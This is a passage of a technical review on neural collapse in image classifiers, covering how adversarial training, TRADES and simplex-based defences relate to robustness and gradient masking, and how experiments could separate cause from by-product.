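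That second simplex was also found in the training set. On test images, robust training produced even less collapse than standard training, for both clean and attacked images. The robust networks classified fewer than 40 per cent of attacked test images correctly, so the true classes could not form tight clusters, however neatly the features were arranged.

The networks also showed robust overfitting. At some point in training, accuracy on attacked test images fell while the fit to attacked training images kept improving. So the long training that produces two matching simplices can reduce robustness on new images. In the final stage of adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images rose again, but so did the NC2 measure, which means the test class means were moving away from a simplex.

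### Robust networks without a simplex

TRADES, which Zhang and others introduced in 2019, keeps the clean image in the loss and adds a penalty for predictions that change under perturbation:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(\bar x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities for the perturbed image $\bar x$ differ from those for $x$. PGD computes $\bar x$ to make this difference large. Su and colleagues used $\beta=6$.

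Training drove both terms towards zero, but the networks did not collapse as they had in adversarial training. The collapse measurements were roughly ten times as high on both clean and attacked training images, and the class means did not approach a simplex even long after training error had reached zero. The results were the same for both architectures, on all three datasets, and with perturbations limited in L2 norm instead of L∞.

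A collapsed simplex with large margins would also bring both terms of the loss close to zero, so collapse is compatible with TRADES, but training does not reach it. Su and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that the penalty discourages the network from becoming more confident on clean images than on perturbed ones. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the correct class has a probability of 0.9 on both the clean and the perturbed image. Raising the clean probability to 0.99 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.095 but raises the penalty by 0.43 if the perturbed probability stays at 0.9. The network can therefore gain confidence on clean images only as fast as on perturbed ones, which could greatly slow the late stage of training in which features contract.

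Su and colleagues conclude that collapse is not necessary for robust classification. Their robustness figures come from a ten-step attack, which might overestimate robustness, but stronger tests of other TRADES networks support the conclusion. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks and counts a network as robust on an image only if all four fail. On CIFAR10, with almost the same radius for both, the published TRADES network had 53.1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, and the published adversarially trained network of Madry and others had 44.0 per cent. Both figures are only about three points below those their developers reported.

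In these published examples, TRADES produces less collapse than adversarial training and is at least as robust. The comparison is indirect, since the networks that were tested with AutoAttack are not the ones in which Su and colleagues measured collapse. The TRADES result rules out the idea that robustness requires a network to come close to a simplex. It doesn't show that a robust network can do without clustering altogether, because features can be ten times as spread out as in adversarial training and still be well separated.

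### Are the early layers robust?

Su and colleagues also computed the class means of the training images at several depths in the networks and classified each image by the nearest mean at that depth. In standard networks, the classifiers built on early layers were right on about 40 per cent of attacked CIFAR10 images, in both the training and the test set, while the full network was wrong on all of them. Attacked images clustered about as much as clean ones in these early layers, but they lost this clustering in later layers.

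The paper describes the early-layer classifier as "quite robust", but the attack targeted the full network, and nobody had tried to fool the early-layer classifier itself. That classifier uses a nearest-mean rule, which compares two classes by a weighted sum of the feature values. A perturbation designed to exploit later layers may be almost unrelated to those weights. It would then act on the early classifier much like random noise, which the earlier arithmetic suggests can be tens of times weaker than a deliberate attack of the same size.

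The 40 per cent accuracy on attacked images may also have little to do with resistance to attack. Su and colleagues write that clean and attacked images are indistinguishable in the early layers. If so, the early classifier should also be right on roughly 40 per cent of clean images, which would make it a weak classifier that happens to be unaffected by an attack aimed at another classifier.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence that rested on similar evidence. The defence compressed each image before classifying it, and its designers had shown that adversarial examples made for the unprotected classifier stopped working after compression. An attack on the compression and classifier together succeeded with a median change of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

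An attack on the early-layer classifier would be simple to build. For an image of class $y$, with $h_\ell$ as the features at layer $\ell$ and $\mu^\ell_c$ as the class means there, one would minimise

$$\lVert h_\ell(x+\delta)-\mu^\ell_j\rVert^2-\lVert h_\ell(x+\delta)-\mu^\ell_y\rVert^2$$

for each wrong class $j$ in turn. The prediction changes as soon as this quantity drops below zero for any $j$. The gradient passes through only a few layers, so it should be easier to compute and follow than the gradient of the whole network. *On Adaptive Attacks* used a close relative of this method against another defence, which classified images from features extracted by a VGG network. The attack moved those features towards the features of a clean image from a different class, and it succeeded every time.

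The early-layer figure would therefore probably drop under a direct attack, but Su and colleagues did not run one, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Early layers may stretch distances less than the whole network does, which would make them more robust, but their class means are also poorly separated, so an attacker has less distance to cover. The finding is better evidence of how ordinary attacks work than of how robust early layers are. It suggests that a perturbation that barely changes the early features grows through the network until it moves the last-layer features from one cluster to another.

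The test of the nearest-mean classifier at the last layer of an adversarially trained network was fairer. Under collapse, this classifier makes the same decisions as the network on the training data, so attacking the network is close to attacking the classifier directly.

### Building equal separation into the network

If a simplex in feature space promoted robustness, imposing one during training should help. Pang and colleagues tested this in 2018 by fixing ten class centres of length 10 in a simplex and training a ResNet-32 to place each image's features near the correct centre. The loss was cross-entropy on scores computed from the squared distances to the centres. The network reached 92 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images, about one point below an ordinary network.

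The basic iterative method (BIM), a forerunner of PGD, reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 5.5 per cent at a radius of 0.04, or about 10 of 255 steps, while the simplex network kept 91.2 per cent. At a radius of 0.20, or 51 steps, the simplex network's accuracy was still 89.7 per cent. This small drop should have been a warning, because accuracy ought to fall substantially when an attacker may change the image five times as much. An almost flat curve suggests that the attack is failing to find perturbations that exist.

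The simplex itself can cause such a failure. Two centres of length 10 are $\sqrt{222}$ apart, so when an image's features are exactly at their class's centre, each wrong class gets a probability of about $e^{-111}$, or less than $10^{-48}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero too, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in, a problem known as gradient masking.

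A targeted attack avoids the problem, because the gradient that pulls the features towards a wrong class is largest when that class has a probability near zero. The 2018 results fit this account. Under a targeted version of BIM, the accuracy of the simplex network fell from 70.0 per cent at the smallest radius to 31.2 per cent at the largest. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation and does not rely on the cross-entropy, succeeded against the simplex network nearly every time, although it needed perturbations about four times as large as for an ordinary network.

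In a later paper, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, tested the 2018 method again and found much less robustness. They proposed a replacement, the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{MMC}}=\tfrac12\lVert h(x)-\mu_y\rVert^2 ,$$

which pulls the features straight to a fixed class centre. Minimising it imposes collapse directly: tight clusters, equally separated centres and a nearest-centre rule. They attacked these networks through the MMC loss itself, to avoid the vanishing gradient. The table gives their results on CIFAR10 as accuracy (%) after 50 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255.

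| Training | Clean images | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 1 or less | 3.6 |
| 2018 simplex method | 92.4 | 1 or less | 9.7 |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| MMC, equally separated centres | 92.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 80.9 | 69.4 | 53.9 |
| Adversarial training, MMC | 81.8 | 70.1 | 55.0 |

Even at face value, these figures are weak evidence that the simplex improves robustness. Networks with randomly placed centres got most of the apparent benefit, so equal separation added only about six points to the gain from tight clustering. The advantage against the Carlini–Wagner attack had also shrunk. The attack now needed perturbations only about 1.4 times as large for the 2018 method as for an ordinary network.

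Stronger attacks then overturned the MMC result. *On Adaptive Attacks* describes an attack that optimises the squared distance to each class centre in turn and counts the network as fooled if any attempt succeeds. At a radius of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255, this brought accuracy below 0.5 per cent. *On Adaptive Attacks* criticises the MMC paper for not testing adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, but Pang and colleagues do report a targeted attack on practically the same distance. The decisive difference may have been trying all the wrong classes for each image, since an attack that fails with one target class can succeed with another.

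Tests with AutoAttack gave the same result. They included two networks listed under Pang and others (2020), evidently MMC networks, since the 55.0 per cent reported for one matches the table above. The network without adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 31.4 per cent, which AutoAttack reduced to 0.00 per cent. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, the one based on cross-entropy left the network's accuracy at 89.5 per cent, while a targeted attack whose loss is a ratio of score differences reduced it to zero. Rescaling all the scores doesn't change this ratio, so extreme scores cannot hide the gradient as easily.

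Pang and colleagues had also tried SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients from the network and instead estimates the slope of the loss from many random changes to the image. As they raised the number of samples per estimate from 128 to 4,096 and then 8,192, accuracy fell from 57 to 41 and then 37 per cent. They took these results as evidence that gradient masking was not responsible for the robustness, but accuracy was still falling at the largest setting, so this test could not establish how robust the network was.

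The MMC network with adversarial training remained robust, although AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy from the reported 55.0 per cent to 43.5. Madry and others' network, which had no imposed simplex, scored about the same, at 44.0 per cent. The two networks differ in other ways, including six points of clean accuracy, so this is not a controlled comparison. In the controlled comparison, MMC beat cross-entropy by 1.1 points, but there is no reason to trust that advantage, because AutoAttack lowered the MMC network's accuracy by 11.5 points and was not run on the cross-entropy network.

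With a different form of adversarial training and twice the radius, MMC appeared to have a far larger advantage, with 45.1 per cent accuracy against 16.0 for cross-entropy. AutoAttack's published test covers only the smaller radius. When the radius doubled, the MMC network lost just eight points, while the cross-entropy network lost 32. The MMC network's small drop might be real, but a failing attack could again have produced the same result.

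Other defences based on separated class targets have had similar problems. One gives each class a binary codeword, trains a set of networks to produce the digits, and predicts the class whose codeword is closest to their output. Its originally reported accuracy on CIFAR10 was 57 per cent under attack at a radius of 0.031. *On Adaptive Attacks* traced this result to numerically unstable gradients and reduced the accuracy to below 5 per cent.

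*Beyond cross-entropy* (2020) also uses the simplex, with a loss that shapes each class's features into a normal distribution centred on one vertex. It reports better robustness than earlier methods against both targeted and untargeted attacks, whether the network is trained from scratch or only fine-tuned. Neither of the two attack studies tested this method, because the paper came out after them. It argues that the simplex removes short paths to a neighbouring decision region, which is true in feature space but was equally true of the MMC networks.

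More recent methods, such as *3D-ANC* and *CCAR*, also rely on feature geometry to resist attacks. The idea behind *3D-ANC* came from work on rare classes, where a fixed simplex helps for reasons unrelated to attacks. The MMC networks had equally separated centres and features trained into clusters with empty space between them, but an attack aimed at the centres still reduced their accuracy to almost zero. The geometry alone is therefore weak evidence that either newer method is robust.

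## Which experiments would separate a cause from a by-product?

Collapse and good performance often occur together, and three hypotheses could explain why. The causal hypothesis is that collapse itself improves accuracy or robustness. The common-cause hypothesis is that something else, such as weight decay, a growing margin or flatness, produces both collapse and the better performance. The by-product hypothesis is that collapse follows from fitting the training data and does not improve performance.

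A simple linear model shows where their predictions differ. Let $T$ be the tightness of the training clusters, $Z$ the strength of a possible common cause and $F$ how closely the network fits its training data. Suppose that

$$T=aZ+cF+u,\qquad \text{accuracy}=bT+dZ+eF+v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ stand for unrelated influences. The causal hypothesis says that $b$ is positive. The common-cause hypothesis says that $b$ is zero but $a$ and $d$ are positive. The by-product hypothesis says that $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so only the fit changes the tightness.

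If an experimenter changes $T$ by $\Delta$ and holds $Z$ and $F$ fixed, accuracy changes by $b\Delta$. Only the causal hypothesis predicts that this change is nonzero. To tell the other two hypotheses apart, the experimenter can change $Z$ at a fixed training loss. Tightness and accuracy should then change together under the common-cause hypothesis, while tightness should stay the same under the by-product hypothesis.

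Zhao and colleagues found that momentum can change collapse at nearly the same training loss, which contradicts the strict by-product hypothesis. A weaker version, in which training settings affect collapse but collapse does not affect accuracy, is still possible. Mixtures are also possible, since $b$ and $d$ could both be positive.

An experiment that varies collapse must be careful about which other variables it holds fixed. Weight decay is safe to fix, because the experimenter sets it before training and collapse cannot alter it. But collapse might improve accuracy by changing margin or flatness, and Ting Han and colleagues suggest such a route through flatness. Holding flatness fixed would hide a real effect that worked this way. An experimenter should therefore report the effect of collapse twice, once with margin and flatness free to change and once with them matched.

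The change also has to happen during training. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) explains why with a support vector machine. One bound on its error depends on the length of the learned weight vector, but stretching that vector after training doesn't change any predictions. The length is informative only because the data and the training method produced it. Similarly, adding layers to a trained network can make it look perfectly collapsed without affecting its accuracy.

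### A correlation that disappears

The numbers in the following table are invented. They describe 12 networks with the same training loss, trained with three strengths of weight decay, two momentum values and two learning rates. Each cell gives tightness, defined as $-\log_{10}$ of NC1, followed by test accuracy in per cent.

| Weight decay | Low momentum, low rate | Low momentum, high rate | High momentum, low rate | High momentum, high rate |
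|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.6 / 92.8 | 0.6 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 92.8 | 1.4 / 93.2 |
| 0.0003 | 1.6 / 93.3 | 1.6 / 93.7 | 2.4 / 93.3 | 2.4 / 93.7 |
| 0.001 | 2.6 / 93.8 | 2.6 / 94.2 | 3.4 / 93.8 | 3.4 / 94.2 |

Across all 12 networks, the correlation between tightness and accuracy is 0.81, so tightness appears to account for 65 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Within each row, where weight decay is fixed, the correlation is exactly zero.

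In the linear model, the slope of accuracy against tightness at equal fit is $b+d\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,Z)/\mathrm{Var}(T)$, where $b$ is the direct effect of tightness. In this example, $b$ is zero, and each step up in weight decay adds 1 to tightness and 0.5 points to accuracy. The line through all 12 networks still rises by 0.40 points per unit of tightness, entirely because of the second term, which reflects the effect of weight decay on accuracy.

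The zero correlation within rows also rules out tighter clusters as the reason weight decay improves accuracy. If they were the reason, any other way of tightening the clusters should help too. High momentum increases tightness by 0.8, which should then raise accuracy by 0.4 points, but accuracy does not change.

### Comparing thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR10 and SVHN and tested about 40 quantities that might predict the generalisation gap. To guard against confounding, they varied seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They also stopped each network at the same training loss, so differences in fit could not explain the results.

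Jiang and colleagues started with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of network pairs that a measure and the generalisation gap rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A measure can score well on $\tau$ for a trivial reason. For example, one that tracks depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth would reach $\tau=0.362$ on their networks.

They therefore also computed $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting. They averaged the results for each setting, then averaged over the seven settings to get a score, $\Psi$. The depth measure has a $\Psi$ of 0.11 because it is useless for the other six settings. In the invented table, tightness has a $\tau$ of 0.73 with accuracy but a $\Psi$ of 0.33, because it ranks the networks perfectly when weight decay changes but gives no information when momentum or the learning rate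 changes.

Changing one setting at a time does not by itself remove confounding. Two networks that differ only in weight decay may differ in collapse and accuracy because weight decay affects both. The evidence is stronger if a measure predicts the gap whichever setting changes, because no single setting can then easily explain the link. Jiang and colleagues call $\Psi$ only a "small step" towards causal conclusions. They also propose a conditional-independence test to distinguish a setting that affects the gap through the measure from one that affects the measure and the gap separately.

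Dziugaite and colleagues object to the averaging. They argue that a theory of generalisation should hold in all the conditions it claims to cover, and that a good average can hide conditions in which the theory always fails. They compared pairs of settings that differ in one respect, training ten networks with different random seeds for each setting. For each pair, they computed the sign-error, the share of comparisons in which a measure predicts the wrong direction of change. They then judged each measure by its highest sign-error across the pairs.

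Over about 1.6 million comparisons, each of 24 measures was always wrong for at least one pair of settings. Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from chance, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width settings (8.2 per cent). Earlier rankings that included comparisons with such small differences were partly based on noise.

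Neither study tested collapse, which had not yet been named when Jiang and colleagues published theirs. But earlier results suggest that collapse on the training set would also fail the worst-case test. In the experiments of Hui and colleagues, the training clusters became looser as the training set grew, although more data normally improves test accuracy. Tightness would therefore predict a change in accuracy in the wrong direction whenever the size of the training set changes. It could still be a useful predictor when the size is fixed, and Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have a limited scope.

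### Geometry as a warning sign

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) used the many-network approach to study how feature geometry relates to transfer to new classes. They trained several types of convolutional network on CIFAR10 with SGD and AdamW, using four learning rates, four weight decays and three random seeds for each combination of type and optimiser. All the networks exceeded 99 per cent training accuracy and reached 88 to 95 per cent on test images. The researchers then froze the features and fitted a linear classifier to CIFAR100 or ImageNet classes.

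Two of their measures come from a theory of how easily a linear classifier can separate clouds of points. The theory asks how many random dimensions one must project $P$ class clouds onto for them to remain separable at least half the time. The answer is

$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R^{-2})}.$$

$D$ is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions of within-class variation that matter for separating the classes. $R$ is the size of the clouds relative to their centres. $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 when the clouds shrink to points. (It is unrelated to the $\Psi$ of Jiang and colleagues.)

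Networks with low effective dimension and low utility on CIFAR10 transferred worse to new classes. By the formula, a low $D$ makes the original classes easier to separate, so the property that helps on the original task is associated with worse transfer. NC1 was a weaker and less consistent predictor, which suggests that the total amount of within-class variance matters less than its arrangement. The pattern did not hold for noisy or blurred CIFAR10 images, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

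The study improves on comparisons between layers of one network, because it compares separately trained networks with similar accuracy. But Chou and colleagues calculated each correlation across the whole range of learning rates and weight decays, so any of them could have arisen in the same way as the one in the invented table. One could check this by recomputing the correlations separately at each weight decay, where there are 12 networks for each type of network and optimiser.

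They also tested the two measures on pretrained ImageNet networks for which the software library PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of weights. Across 14 architectures and nine new datasets, the measures correctly predicted which set would transfer better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy, which always favours the newer weights, was right 37 per cent of the time.

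That is a weak baseline, because always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67 per cent), according to the paper's results. The measures did better only because they favoured the newer weights for one architecture, a wide ResNet, and this choice was right on eight of nine datasets. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to a single family, RegNet, so the comparisons are far from independent.

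The training recipe is a plausible common cause. The newer weights often come from recipe changes such as label smoothing, which lowered the transfer accuracy of frozen features in experiments by Kornblith and colleagues. Chou and colleagues present their measures as warning signs, comparable to blood pressure, and leave causal interventions to future work.

### Changing collapse directly

Intervening during training can give stronger evidence of cause than any correlation. Suppressing collapse is a better test than encouraging it. Jiang and colleagues point out that rewarding a property may bring no improvement because ordinary training already produces it. They also warn that an added penalty can make optimisation harder, so a drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with the property itself.

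The effects may also be small. The median terminal-phase gain is 0.35 points. If accuracy varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, an experimenter needs about 12 networks per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. With three per group, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.7 points, so finding no difference would not rule out a gain of this size.

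The table lists four experiments and the result that would count against each hypothesis.

| What changes | Against the causal hypothesis | Against a common cause alone | Against a mere by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread in the directions the classifier uses | More spread costs no accuracy | It costs accuracy at equal weight decay, margin and flatness | It costs accuracy at equal training loss |
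| Angles between classes, at equal spread | Other shapes match the simplex | The simplex is more accurate at equal weight decay, margin and flatness | The simplex is more accurate at equal training loss |
| Label noise and spread | Tighter clusters bring no gain, even with clean labels | They bring a gain at equal weight decay, margin and flatness | They bring a gain at equal training loss |
| Spread, at a fixed Lipschitz constant | Tighter networks are no harder to fool | They are harder to fool at equal weight decay, margin and flatness | They are harder to fool at equal training loss |

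**Spread in used and ignored directions.** Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions the classifier uses, which are those spanned by the differences between its class weight vectors. The experimenter measures

$$S_{\text{used}}=\operatorname{Ave}\lVert P(h-\mu_y)\rVert^2,\qquad S_{\text{ignored}}=\operatorname{Ave}\lVert (I-P)(h-\mu_y)\rVert^2,$$

dividing both by the average squared distance between the projected class means. A penalty then pushes each ratio towards a high or a low target, which gives four groups of networks. The classifier moves during training, so $P$ has to be updated at every step. A further group gets a penalty of the same strength on randomly chosen directions, to show how much harm comes from the penalty itself. The measurements are both ratios on training and test images, training loss, test accuracy, weight norms, margins and relative flatness.

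Training loss and average margin cannot both stay fixed when the used spread changes. With two classes, a correctly classified example with a large margin $m$ has a loss of about $e^{-m}$. If margins follow a normal distribution with mean $\bar m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average loss is about $e^{-\bar m+s^2/2}$. A network with $\bar m=10$ and no spread therefore has the same loss as one with $\bar m=12$ and $s=2$. An experiment therefore needs to compare the network with more spread to two networks with little spread, one with the same loss and one with the same average margin. If the network with more spread is less accurate than both, the spread is the likely reason.

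The suppression experiment by Ting Han and colleagues covers part of this design, but it does not separate the used directions from the ignored ones, or NC1 from NC2.

An experiment can vary the arrangement of the class means (NC2) without varying within-class collapse (NC1) by freezing the classifier in a shape other than the simplex. For ten classes, the classifier could be an orthoplex in five dimensions, which consists of five pairs of opposite vectors, with the pairs at right angles to each other. Ten equally spaced points on a circle would be a more extreme choice. Class weights that are all at right angles would not work, because they form a simplex once centred. The unconstrained features model predicts variability collapse for any fixed classifier, so the simplex, the orthoplex and the circle can all have tight clusters.

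Comparing the simplex with the orthoplex at equal training loss changes little besides the angles, but comparing it with the circle also changes the scale fivefold. Let $r$ be the length of the weight vectors times that of the features. The simplex has a loss of 0.00013 at $r=10$. The orthoplex reaches the same loss at $r=11$, and the circle reaches it at $r=50$.

Combining each shape with both tight and loose clusters, using the penalty from the previous experiment, would separate the effects of NC1 and NC2. The experimenter should check that the class means take the intended shape. Classes should also be assigned to vertices at random in each run, because an orthoplex places some pairs of classes further apart than others. NC4 is not a useful measurement here, because Zhao and colleagues found that it holds whenever training accuracy approaches 100 per cent, however weak the other three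 properties are.

Earlier work covers part of this design by showing that classifiers fixed as cubes or orthoplexes matched the accuracy of a learned one. Zhao and colleagues cover another part. They trained ResNet9 networks on MNIST with mixtures of Adam's coupled weight decay and AdamW's decoupled weight decay, keeping the total at 0.0005. As the coupled share grew, NC2 and NC3 moved steadily closer to collapse, but validation accuracy hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against a benefit from the simplex, because networks make so few errors on MNIST that accuracy has little room to improve.

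An experimenter could train networks with, say, 0, 10 and 20 per cent wrong labels to the same training loss and the same NC1, measured with the labels used in training. Test accuracy will almost certainly fall as the noise increases, but that would only confirm that training collapse is not sufficient for good accuracy.

A more informative experiment would vary the tightness of the clusters at each level of label noise. If collapse helps a network learn from correct labels, tighter clusters should raise accuracy when the labels are clean. With wrong labels the effect might reverse, because tightening pulls mislabelled images further into the wrong clusters. A reversal would be evidence that collapse affects generalisation, but in a direction that depends on label quality.

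Mislabelling images also reduces the number of correct labels, so a training set of 50,000 images with 20 per cent wrong labels should be compared with a clean set of 40,000. Because fitting noisy labels usually takes longer, the experimenter has to record the number of steps and the weight norms, along with NC1 on test images. Nguyen and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they varied the noise and measured the spread of test features.

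**Robustness at a fixed Lipschitz constant.** The experimenter builds networks from layers that cannot increase distances and uses the same kind of penalty to vary how tightly each class's features cluster. These layers cap the Lipschitz constant at 1, but a network may stretch distances by less than that, so the experimenter also has to measure how quickly the differences between class scores change near each test image.

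The experiments should compare networks with equal accuracy on clean images. The main outcome should be the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, rather than accuracy at a single radius. Tight clusters may improve robustness by increasing the margins, so one comparison should let the margins differ and another should match them. Su and colleagues used TRADES to train networks that were robust without approaching a simplex. This is partial evidence that robustness does not require one, but the experiment did not hold the Lipschitz constant fixed.

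Gradient masking can make a cross-entropy attack fail on tightly collapsed networks, and collapse would then look protective. Attacks on a learned classifier should therefore target differences between class scores, while attacks on a nearest-class-mean rule should try to move the features closer to each wrong class mean in turn. A gradient-free attack provides a further check. Accuracy should fall to zero at a large enough perturbation radius, and adding more attack steps should not lower it further.

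In these networks, the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$. If the tight networks' guaranteed radius is larger than the smallest successful perturbation of the loose networks, a weak attack cannot explain the difference in robustness.
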